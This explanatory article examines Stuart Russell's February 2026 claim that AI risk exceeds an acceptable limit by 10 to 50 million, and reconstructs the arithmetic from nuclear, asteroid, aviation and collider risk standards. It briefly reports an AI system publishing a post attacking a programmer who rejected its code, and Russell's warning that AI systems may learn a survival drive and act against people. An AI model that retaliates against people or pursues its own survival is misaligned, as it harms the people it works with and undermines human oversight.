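# Stuart Russell's comparison of acceptable risk with AI risk (New Delhi, February 2026)

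## What Russell said in New Delhi, and where

On 18 February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an audience in New Delhi that the development of artificial intelligence (AI) was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" from an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. He was comparing two probabilities. The first is the acceptable risk level (the limit, for short), which is the highest probability of a grave harm, per unit of time, that a society tolerates, or ought to tolerate. The second is the estimated probability that AI will cause that harm. The risk factor is the estimated risk divided by the limit, so a technology that just meets its limit has a risk factor of 1. Russell put AI's risk factor at 10 million or more.

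In the talk, he also criticised the habit of building capable systems first and adding safety later, and called on governments to impose strict safety requirements.

Mint, an Indian business newspaper, is the only source for this account of the talk, including the figure, the criticism of safety as an afterthought, and the demand on governments. Other accounts of the event mention none of these. Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026), a story about the evening from the news agency ANI, quotes a prime minister, a Turing Award winner and six other speakers, but not Russell. Two attendees who later wrote up their week recall a talk by Russell, moderated by Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI, but they describe a technical discussion of inverse reinforcement learning (a method by which a machine works out what a person wants from what the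 person does) and protocols for controlling AI systems.

So only one source gives the exact wording, but Russell had already made the argument elsewhere. A January 2026 column in The New World, a British weekly, credits him with the same comparison: people might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction from AI, but some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, which is 10 million times higher. Given that earlier figure, "10 to 50 million" almost certainly means 10 million to 50 million, not a range starting at ten.

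The harm that the figure refers to is less clear. "Catastrophic risk" can mean extinction, where AI causes the death of all humans, or loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. The New World's columnist writes that developers should prove that the risk of losing control is below a threshold, but within a few lines gives a limit on extinction risk as the example. The difference matters because a person could think loss of control is fairly likely and still expect humanity to survive it.

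### The speaker

Russell has worked in AI for more than 40 years. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that universities around the world have taught from since it came out in 1995. Fortune (2026) also mentions that in 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on making AI systems that stay under human control.

According to the Singapore Conference on AI's speaker biography, *Stuart RUSSELL*, Russell studied physics at Oxford and then computer science at Stanford, where he took his doctorate in 1986 before joining Berkeley. The biography also lists his work with the United Nations on a seismic monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. That work is relevant here because such a system has to pick out a rare and very serious event from a great deal of harmless noise. In 2019 he set out his worries about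 advanced AI for general readers in *Human Compatible*.

Russell also heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional society with several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations. Kerala Kaumudi's *Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer* (2026) gives his title as president. IASEAI was one of the two hosts of the event where he spoke on 18 February, which partly explains his presence.

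### AI Safety Connect Day

Russell spoke at AI Safety Connect Day, which took place alongside the India AI Impact Summit. The Indian government hosted the summit as part of a series of international AI meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a main focus on safety. Brookings, the American think tank, described the New Delhi summit as continuing a shift, already visible in Paris the year before, away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions. Cyrus Hodes, who co-founded AI Safety Connect, told ANI that "the word safety keeps missing from the title." According to Brookings, side events, including AI Safety Connect, have become more formal venues for people whom the main agenda leaves out.

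The organisers, AI Safety Connect, described the day as a high-level, invitation-only side event at The Imperial, a hotel in New Delhi. They expected about 250 policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, and ANI's reporter counted about that many. The programme ran from 9:30 a.m. until an evening reception, with speeches and panels followed by parallel sessions on technical research and on policy. The funders were the Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology) and a fund called AISTOF.

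Russell's call for strict requirements would not have stood out much among the speakers. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, had opened the day by calling it "absolutely irresponsible" to release AI without regulating its dangers. Dick Schoof, then prime minister of the Netherlands, urged middle-sized countries to act together without waiting for the United States and China. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the European AI Office, presented the European Union's voluntary codes of practice. At least some of those whose methods Russell was criticising also took part. People from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon Web Services and the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own safety body, sat on panels about how companies approach safety.

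Like Russell, SaferAI, a non-profit group, used numbers. In a side session on quantitative risk modelling, it presented work that had tried to measure how much AI misuse adds to the risk of cyberattacks. The two attendees singled out this presentation and found it a relief after the vagueness of the main summit.

The two attendees were more critical of a workshop about unacceptable risks. It built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement with more than 100 prominent signatories that asks governments to agree on behaviours that an AI system must never show, whatever its benefits. Participants largely agreed with one another, the attendees wrote, but they wondered what such agreement achieves when the official summit next door does not treat safety as a priority. They complained more sharply that, across the event as a whole, many policymakers and some of the newer researchers could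 not name the evidence behind their own statements about risk when pressed for specifics. This is the impression of two visitors who described themselves as new to policy work, but it suggests that a figure like 50 million could pass without a challenge in that setting.

### Russell's other appearances that week

Russell spoke in New Delhi several times within five days, so it is easy to attribute his words to the wrong occasion. Journalists have done this with other speakers. The Manila Times' *GenAI risks overtake safety systems," says tech experts* (2026), a story about AI Safety Connect Day, includes remarks that ministers from Singapore and Malaysia made on a different stage two days later.

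Russell's best-known statement from that week, about Russian roulette, comes from an interview with the news agency AFP on Tuesday 17 February, the day before the talk. He said that governments that let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". Courthouse News, Fortune and the Indian broadcaster NDTV carried the interview. In it, Russell says the heads of the big AI companies understand the danger and would like to "disarm", but cannot do so alone while their competitors carry on, which is why he turns to governments. The harm he names is AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage", so here loss of control comes first and destruction follows from it. He used the roulette image to describe who takes the gamble and who has to bear the risk, so the probability it implies (one bullet in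 six chambers) should not be read as his estimate.

A registration form for AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Diplomacy* listed Russell among the speakers at a closed-door session inside the official summit on the same Tuesday.

He also appeared at a summit organised by NDTV, where he said governments should look at the risks and ["set acceptable levels of risk"](NDTV) for each type of consequence. This was the closest he came to the reasoning behind the risk factor, but he didn't give a figure.

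According to the same report, he predicted that leaders may act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In NDTV's other story from the event, he said that "we seem to be in the process, today, of losing control", and recalled that Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would outstrip human powers. Kerala Kaumudi reported an anecdote he told on a television programme that week, probably this one, about an AI system that published a post attacking a programmer who had rejected its code.

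On 20 February Russell opened a panel of ministers and officials at the main summit. The Indian government's summary, the National e-Governance Division's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, says the panel was meant to help developing economies shape safety standards through collective action. Russell spoke only briefly, and the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) contains no risk factor. He said engineers have to find out how to build safe systems at all, and governments have to make sure that "those systems get built" and no others. He argued that because the harms cross borders, countries must coordinate so that they do not originate anywhere. His remarks support Mint's account of what he wants from governments, but in gentler language.

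Russell then spoke with the journalist Shoma Chaudhury in a filmed conversation dated 21 February, Synapse's *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026). In November he returned to the city for another newspaper's summit. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), he warned there that AI systems which learn from people pick up a drive to survive, and that this could give them a reason to act against people first if they faced a general threat.

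### A show of hands, and what ten per cent means

At AI Safety Connect Day, a moderator asked who believed there was at least a ten per cent probability of humanity losing control of AI, and almost every hand went up, according to *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw* (Peer, 2026). This seems to have happened when the investor Jaan Tallinn and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio shared the stage, not during Russell's talk. Tallinn commented that "everyone will die in the end", which again moves from loss of control to extinction.

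The vote is weak evidence about the real probability, because the organisers had invited people with an interest in AI safety and everyone could see how their neighbours voted. It does show that a figure of one in ten, which sounds extreme elsewhere, was ordinary in that room. The question as Peer reports it also did not specify a time period, so nobody can compare the answer with a regulatory limit on risk per year.

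Take a house by a river with a one in 100 chance of flooding in any given year. That is its annual risk. A family that takes out a 30-year mortgage on the house cares more about the cumulative risk, the probability of at least one flood in the whole 30 years. To find it, start with the chance of staying dry, which is 0.99 each year. If the risk stays the same and one year has no influence on the next, the chance of staying dry for 30 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.74. The cumulative risk is the remainder, 26 per cent. In general, for an annual risk *p* over *n* years:

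cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is very small, this is almost exactly *n* times *p*. An annual risk of one in 100 million adds up to about one in a million over a century.

The same formula also converts a cumulative probability into an annual risk. If the people who raised their hands meant ten per cent over the next decade, the annual risk is about one in 95. If they meant ten per cent over a century, it is about one in 950. Both figures assume a constant annual risk, which is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

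Powers of ten make numbers of this size easier to handle. One in 100 is 10⁻², one in a million is 10⁻⁶, and one in 100 million is 10⁻⁸. Each drop of one in the exponent is a step that makes the event ten times less likely, so Russell's factor of 10 million is seven steps. If the family by the river wanted to cut its flood risk by that factor, it would need a house that floods, on average, once in a billion years. The difference between 10 million and 50 million is less than one step, so the width of Russell's range matters far less than whether the two probabilities behind it cover the same harm and the same length of time.

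## How the factor of 10 to 50 million is calculated

Russell's range is 10 million to 50 million. In January, he had given only the lower figure in an interview at a conference in Munich that The New World's *Germansplaining* reported.

His usual limit for extinction is one in 100 million per year, which he reaches by comparison with nuclear plants and asteroid strikes. Dividing a 10 per cent risk and a 50 per cent risk by that limit gives the two ends of his range:

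0.10 ÷ 0.00000001 = 10,000,000

0.50 ÷ 0.00000001 = 50,000,000

These inputs are reconstructed from Russell's other statements. The lower pair is fairly secure, because he used exactly those two numbers in Munich. The 50 per cent is more of a guess, though the figure was certainly in circulation. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on the subject, quotes 2024 estimates of 50 per cent from Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, and more than 50 per cent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit*, a short web article about the summit week, mentions AI engineers who put extinction at 60 to 70 per cent, but that would make the top of the range 60 or 70 million rather than 50 million.

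Keeping the risk at 10 per cent and tightening the limit to one in 500 million also gives a factor of 50 million. That limit is roughly Russell's estimate of the yearly chance of an extinction-level asteroid. The width of his range could therefore reflect doubt about the limit as easily as doubt about AI.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

Russell gave at least five other versions of this comparison in the months before New Delhi. He gave one under oath on 2 December 2025, before the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's move to for-profit status. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that a questioner asked him whether anyone could reliably put a percentage on the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work). He cited an estimate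 of 25 per cent, which he attributed to the economist Daron Acemoglu, and said that several leading researchers and chief executives were "all in this range". He said the level people would accept was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", but did not divide one figure by the other.

The comparison stayed in the pre-trial record. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that the judge ruled in April 2026 that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe in front of the jury. She told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

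Russell gave the fullest version of the calculation two days after the testimony, in The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). He worked out the limit aloud, considering values from one in ten million to one in a billion before settling on one in 100 million per year. He and the host then compared this with 25 per cent, the chief executives' own estimate, and concluded that the companies were "off by a factor of multiple millions". Dividing 25 per cent by one in 100 million gives 25 million, but Russell went on to call the 25 per cent "just a seat of the pants guess", which is a good reason not to give an exact factor.

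At a question session of Russell's association, IASEAI, on 29 January 2026, the estimate was 20 per cent and the limit was again one in 100 million per year, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026).

A newspaper interview from late 2025 differs from the other sources. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth (2025) quotes Russell as setting the limit at one in 100 million to one in a billion and concluding that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The same article lists estimates of 10, 20 and 25 per cent from heads of AI companies. Dividing those estimates by that limit gives at least 10 million, a hundred times Russell's lower figure of 100,000.

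| Occasion | Limit on extinction | Estimated risk | Factor given | Estimate divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trial testimony, 2 December 2025 | 1 in 100 million per year | about 25% | none | 25 million |
| Podcast, 4 December 2025 | 1 in 100 million per year | 25% | "multiple millions" | 25 million |
| Newspaper interview, late 2025 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10–25% | 100,000 to 1 million | 10 million to 250 million |
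| Munich, January 2026 | 1 in 100 million | about 10% | 10 million | 10 million |
| IASEAI session, 29 January 2026 | 1 in 100 million per year | 20% | none | 20 million |
| New Delhi, 18 February 2026 | 1 in 100 million (reconstructed) | 10–50% (reconstructed) | 10 million to 50 million | 10 million to 50 million |

Russell may have arrived at the newspaper figure by dividing by the wrong limits. Dividing a 10 per cent risk by the nuclear limits he often quotes, one in a million and one in ten million, gives exactly 100,000 and a million. Or he may have spread the risk over time. Ten per cent over a century is about one in 950 per year, and dividing that by his two extinction limits also gives roughly 100,000 and a million. The quotation fits both explanations. If the second is right, he had already spread the risk over time, as the New Delhi figure needs to do.

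Apart from that interview, Russell's limit hardly changes, but the estimate ranges from 10 per cent to 25 and apparently to 50, depending on whom he is quoting. The harm also varies slightly. Whitworth describes the 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as a probability of catastrophic harm to humanity, while on the podcast Russell calls it a risk of extinction. When Russell says there what developers should have to prove, he applies the limit to "extinction or loss of control, let's say".

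### A limit per year and a risk per decade

A more serious problem is that Russell's limit is a probability per year, while the estimates he divides by it mostly cover much longer periods or no stated period. Mostaque said his 50 per cent was for an "undefined time period". Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was thinking of the years up to 2100 when she gave 20 per cent in 2023. More recent estimates tend to use a decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put it at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Both spoke months after Russell's talk, so he cannot have had their estimates in mind.

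Dividing a ten-year risk by a one-year limit is like comparing a worker's pay for a decade with someone else's annual salary. The formula for the flood-prone house fixes this if one runs it backwards. With *P* for the cumulative risk over *T* years, 1 − *P* equals (1 − *p*)^*T*, and taking the *T*-th root of both sides gives:

annual risk *p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

A 10 per cent risk over ten years is an annual risk of about 1.05 per cent, because the tenth root of 0.9 is 0.9895. Dividing that by one in 100 million gives a factor of about 1 million. A 50 per cent risk over ten years is an annual risk of about 6.7 per cent, because the tenth root of 0.5 is 0.933, and the factor is about 6.7 million. So if Russell's two estimates were for a decade, the factor would be roughly 1 to 7 million instead of 10 to 50 million.

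(The upper figure falls by less than ten times because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. Ten years at 5 per cent each would add up to only 40 per cent, so the yearly figure has to be higher than 5.)

### If the danger comes all at once

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. Russell could reply that if the danger lies in switching on the first system that is cleverer than people, most of the 10 per cent falls in the year when somebody does that. Averaging over ten years would then understate the risk in that year. A regulator who allows a risk of one in 100 million in any year would not accept 10 per cent in one year just because the other nine were safe.

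One of the estimates can be compared with Russell's limit without conversion. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked in 2011 about the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", according to *If Anyone Builds It*. That is 5 million to 50 million times Russell's limit, close to the factor of 10 to 50 million that Russell gave in New Delhi. Legg added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

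If the ten-year risk is 10 per cent, at least one year must carry a risk of 1.05 per cent or more, however the risk is spread over the decade, because otherwise the total would fall short of 10 per cent. No single year can carry more than the full 10 per cent, so the risk in the worst year is between 1 million and 10 million times Russell's limit. For a ten-year risk of 50 per cent, it is between 6.7 million and 50 million times the limit. Russell's figures are the upper ends of these two ranges.

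The upper end, though, applies only if the year in which the decisive system will arrive is known. If it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, the chance of disaster in a particular year is back to about 1 per cent. The factor of 10 million makes sense for a developer who is about to switch on a finished system and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will kill everyone within months. Russell used it to describe AI development in February 2026, where it makes less sense.

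Russell's favourite image suggests both a one-off risk and a recurring one. He told Whitworth that building such systems is like putting the whole world on an aeroplane that has never had a test flight, and that takes off and never lands. The missing test flight suggests a danger concentrated at take-off, but a plane that never lands must also keep flying "perfectly for ever", a risk that recurs every year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, spread his estimate over the ten years after the arrival of powerful AI. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most people die, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future in some way. Converted to annual risks, these give factors of about 2.2 million and 6 million. Widening the harm from mass death to any permanent ruin therefore makes less than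 a threefold difference, far less than spreading the risk over a century instead of one year.

### Other estimates and looser limits

The table below applies the same conversion to a wider set of inputs. One of the three limits is Russell's own for extinction. The other two are limits he quotes for a meltdown at a nuclear plant, which are one in a million per year as the ordinary requirement and one in ten million per year for the best plants. The lowest estimate, 0.38 per cent by 2100, is the median that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave for extinction from AI in a 2022 tournament.

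| Estimated risk | Annual risk | Factor, limit of 1 in 100 million | Factor, limit of 1 in 10 million | Factor, limit of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all in one year | 50% | 50 million | 5 million | 500,000 |
| 10%, all in one year | 10% | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 50% over 10 years | 6.7% | 6.7 million | 670,000 | 67,000 |
| One in three over 10 years | 4.0% | 4.0 million | 400,000 | 40,000 |
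| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 1.05 million | 105,000 | 10,500 |
| 20% over 77 years | 0.29% | 290,000 | 29,000 | 2,900 |
| 10% over 100 years | 0.105% | 105,000 | 10,500 | 1,050 |
| 0.38% over 78 years | 0.0049% | 4,900 | 490 | 49 |

The factor ranges from 49 to 50,000,000, roughly a millionfold difference, so the number Russell gave depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The factor reaches one million only if the danger arrives all at once, or if his strict limit is combined with an estimated risk of at least 10 per cent over the coming decade. With the same limit, a 10 per cent risk spread over a century gives a factor of about 100,000.

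The claim that the estimated risk far exceeds the limit does hold up. Every estimate in the table is at least several thousand times Russell's own limit. The smallest ratio in the table is still about fifty, and it comes from comparing a very low estimate with a limit that engineers apply to a single power station.

Reversing that result takes either an extremely loose limit or an extremely low estimate of the risk. On the podcast, Russell recalled that nuclear plants had started out with a meltdown risk of about one in 10,000 per year. The superforecasters' figure is about half that, so it would be acceptable under that limit, though it is hard to see why the limit for human extinction should be the same as for a meltdown at an early reactor. Someone who keeps Russell's limit and thinks AI meets it has to believe that the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is below about one in 1.3 million.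 Some people who regard the whole idea as science fiction may believe that, but the superforecasters' median is nearly 5,000 times higher.

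## Where the limit of one in 100 million comes from

Russell derives the limit of one in 100 million from comparisons with nuclear power and asteroids. Society already tolerates a small chance of a nuclear meltdown, and he argues that the limit for extinction must be lower because extinction is far worse. Asteroids already pose a natural risk of extinction, and he reasons that people could accept a man-made risk of about the same size.

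Russell doesn't always use both asteroids and nuclear power. In the testimony that PC Gamer quotes, he used only asteroids and asked for a risk "comparable or better than the background risk". In his interview with Whitworth, he used only nuclear power. On The Diary Of A CEO, he combined them. The host, Steven Bartlett, first suggested 0.0001 as a tolerable chance of extinction, and after Russell mentioned the limit for meltdowns, they discussed figures as low as one in a trillion. Russell then cited the asteroid risk of one in 500 million to one in a billion per year, and settled on a figure between that and the risk from the best nuclear plants.

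So the limit is a compromise between two comparisons. It allows at least five times the asteroid risk that Russell estimated on the podcast. Unless that estimate was too low, the limit fails the test he had set under oath two days earlier.

### Asteroids

Geologists estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting and dating craters. Astronomers count the asteroids whose orbits cross the Earth's and calculate how often one should strike. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, list an average of one impact every 500,000 years by asteroids at least 1 km across, and one every 6 million years by those at least 5 km across. They doubt that a 1 km asteroid would threaten the human species. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, uses a figure of one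 in 100 million per year for asteroids 10 km across, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs.

Fossils give a rough check. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors count five major mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 108 million years. Russell was apparently attempting the same calculation on the podcast when he spoke of "half a dozen" such events. He didn't say over what period, but six in 541 million years is one in 90 million, which is much closer to his final limit of one in 100 million than to the one in 500 million he gave.

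The fossil figure is only a rough guide to asteroids, because huge volcanic eruptions probably caused some of those extinctions. Including 13 lesser mass extinctions raises the rate to one every 30 million years. Because people might survive a disaster that wiped out most other species, Kent lowers the estimate by up to a factor of ten, which puts the chance of human extinction by asteroid between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year.

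The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of extinction by asteroid or comet at around one in a million over the next century, which is again one in 100 million per year. That figure covers objects of all sizes. For asteroids over 10 km, the chance of an impact in the next century is about one in 150 million, or one in 15 billion per year, because astronomers have found nearly all of them and know that none of those is on its way. A limit based on the current risk from these largest asteroids would be 150 times stricter than Russell's. It would also have tightened as telescope surveys progressed, even though those surveys have no bearing on the risk from AI.

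Including other natural risks would raise the limit. Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking that his best guess for all natural risks together was about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year, which is 100 times Russell's limit.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors explain why the natural risk can't be much higher than that. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. They would have had about a one in ten chance of lasting that long at a rate of one in 87,000, and about a one in a million chance at a rate of one in 14,000. So the true rate is probably below one in 87,000 and almost certainly below one in 14,000. If we count the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back 2 million years, the rate is probably below one in 870,000.

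Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record could be luck. The three researchers tested this possibility with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. In the simplest model, the ceiling less than doubles, because lucky survivors of a high extinction rate would mostly have developed science early and so have a short history. The argument fails only if humans had almost no chance of developing science in much less than 200,000 years.

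The "background risk" is about one in a million, one in 100 million or one in 15 billion per year, depending on which hazards one includes and whether one uses the long-run average or current observations of the sky. Russell's figure of one in 100 million is a reasonable choice among these estimates.

### Should nature set the standard?

A natural rate says how often something happens. It takes a further argument to get from there to what people may impose on each other, and no regulator has adopted the asteroid rate as a limit. Some physicists have considered it. Kent reports that people who helped to make policy at the Brookhaven and CERN laboratories discussed an "asteroid test" around 2000, by which a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion per year. (A stricter version asks for a risk that is very small compared with one in a billion.)

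Kent found that many thoughtful people accepted some version of the test, but he sided with those who thought it irrational. He points out that everyone alive will very likely die of natural causes within 120 years, yet nobody would accept this as a defence from an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year without their consent. He also doubts that asteroids are a suitable benchmark, because people may be able to deflect them, and a risk that people can remove is hardly one they have agreed to live with. He may have been too hopeful about deflection, since according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, none of the methods proposed so far would work on an asteroid big enough to cause extinction.

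Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has written on the risk of nuclear war, used the same benchmark before Russell did. Hellman would call the risk acceptable if nuclear deterrence had a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, comparable to the risk of an extinction-level asteroid. He uses this as an obviously tolerable case to contrast with a failure rate of 1 per cent, not as the highest risk that anyone should accept. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable nuclear risks*, he instead took the criterion that a 1957 American weapons report had used for accidental detonations and applied it to a full-scale nuclear war. The acceptable risk was then about 0.0005 per cent per year, or one in 200,000, which is 500 times higher than the asteroid figure.

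### What nuclear regulators ask for

A problem with deriving the limit from nuclear risk is that Russell's starting figure, the chance of a meltdown, varies. The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports that he gave it as one in a million per year in Munich. Whitworth and *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit* both report one in ten million. On the podcast, Russell gave both figures, using one in ten million for the best plants.

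The word "meltdown" is used for two events that regulators distinguish. In core damage, the fuel overheats and starts to melt. In a large release, a lot of radioactive material then escapes from the plant. About half of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but very little material escaped, whereas Chernobyl was a large release. A large release is rarer and worse than core damage, so its limits are lower, usually by a factor of ten.

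Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, collected the figures that national regulators use. Here are some of them, per reactor per year:

| Country | Core damage | Large or large early release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| China, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Canada, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
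| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| India | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |

Russell's one in a million therefore matches the limit that several countries set for a large release from a new plant. It also matches the limits on meltdowns in India and the Netherlands, but it is 100 times stricter than the American objective of one in 10,000 for core damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff already used that American figure in a paper on the agency's safety goals (NRC, 1997). It hasn't changed since, although Russell described it on the podcast as the industry's starting point.

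The international guidance is similar. INSAG-12, a 1999 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, set targets for core damage of one in 10,000 for existing plants and one in 100,000 for future ones. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria, and several other countries treat theirs as goals or rough guides instead of legal limits.

Plants often do better than the rules require, at least on paper. Japanese utilities calculate core damage frequencies of between one in a million and one in 100,000 for their operating reactors. For the AP1000, one of the newer American designs, Westinghouse calculated about one in 2 million for core damage and one in 17 million for a large release. So one in ten million is a fair description of the best plants if Russell means a large release. (Whether anyone can trust a calculated probability that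 small is a separate problem.)

These are also limits for a single reactor. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, a risk of one in a million each adds up to about one in 2,500 per year that one of them has the accident. A limit on extinction has to cover all AI systems together, since humanity can go extinct only once. If 20 companies each ran a system that just met one in 100 million, the total risk would be one in 5 million. Russell seems to mean a limit for the whole world, in which case each developer would get only a share of it.

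One rule in American nuclear policy starts from a background risk, as Russell's asteroid argument does. Under this rule, the risk that a reactor accident promptly kills someone living nearby should not exceed a tenth of one per cent of that person's risk of death from all other accidents. Gordon and colleagues report that this is usually translated as one in 2 million per year. The regulator thus limits the new risk to a thousandth of the existing one, while Russell would allow it to be roughly the same size. Applying the regulator's ratio to the asteroid rate of one in 100 million would give a limit of one in 100 billion.

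### Aviation's one in a billion

Russell has also cited aviation as a model, along with nuclear power and medicines, for instance at ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a United Nations event. Aviation's best-known limit looks stricter than his. American and European rules for large aircraft require any failure that would destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour.

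The standard applies per flight hour to each type of catastrophic failure in the aircraft's own systems, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to crashes in general. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the standard has a chance of about one in 330,000 per year of suffering a given failure of this kind. Engineers derived the standard from past accidents. There had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Engineers assumed that a plane has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

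Aviation's limit is a poor source for an extinction limit because it depends on a count of failure types and covers at most a few hundred people at a time. The method behind it is more useful. Engineers began with a total risk that the public seemed to tolerate and divided it among the things that could go wrong. A regulator who adopted Russell's limit would similarly have to divide it among AI developers and their systems.

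### Limits that fall as the death toll rises

Russell's central claim in his argument from nuclear risk is that the worse an outcome would be, the lower its acceptable probability. Some regulators have put numbers on how much lower that probability should be.

Britain's "tolerability of risk" approach sorts risks into those that nobody should have to bear, those too small to worry about, and a band in between where the operator must keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For nuclear sites, the regulator marks the edges of the band with a basic safety level, which new facilities should meet, and a basic safety objective, below which it generally stops pressing for improvements. According to Gordon and colleagues, the level for the risk of death to a person off the site is one in 10,000 per year, and the objective is one in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people,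 the figures are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that, for industry in general, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 per year. Risk analysts usually extend this limit in proportion, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely.

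The Dutch rule for nuclear accidents is steeper. The yearly probability of an accident that kills *n* people off the site must stay below

0.001 ÷ *n*²

for any *n* above ten. A hundred deaths must be rarer than one in 10 million, and a thousand rarer than one in a billion. Squaring the number of deaths makes one large accident count for much more than many small ones with the same total.

Under this formula, the Dutch regulator's limit reaches one in 100 million for an accident that kills about 316 people, roughly as many as a full airliner carries. Russell would apply the same limit to the end of humanity.

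The British and Dutch rules were not written with 8 billion deaths in mind, and extrapolating from them should not be treated as law. But the extrapolation does affect the argument Russell gave Whitworth, which goes from a limit of one in ten million for a meltdown to between one in 100 million and one in a billion for extinction. This treats extinction as 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown. Russell said on the podcast that Chernobyl may have killed tens of thousands of people indirectly. Even if the toll was 80,000, extinction would kill 100,000 times as many people, and reducing the limit in proportion would give one in a trillion, which is much stricter than the limit Russell proposes.

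### The collider debate

Physicists have argued before about an explicit limit on the risk of extinction. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. In the worst case, a strangelet would absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth.

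For the reaction to start, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to exist, and the collider would have to be able to make one that survived long enough. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who went through a similar list, called most of the conditions unlikely, and concluded that if all of them held "there just might be a problem".

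Two groups of physicists tried to set an upper limit on the risk without relying on theory alone. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The group that reviewed the question for Brookhaven used this fact to calculate upper limits between one in 100,000 and two in 100 billion for the collider's planned ten years of operation, depending on the assumptions. A CERN group used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a limit of two in 100 million for the same ten years, which it called a "safe and stringent upper bound".

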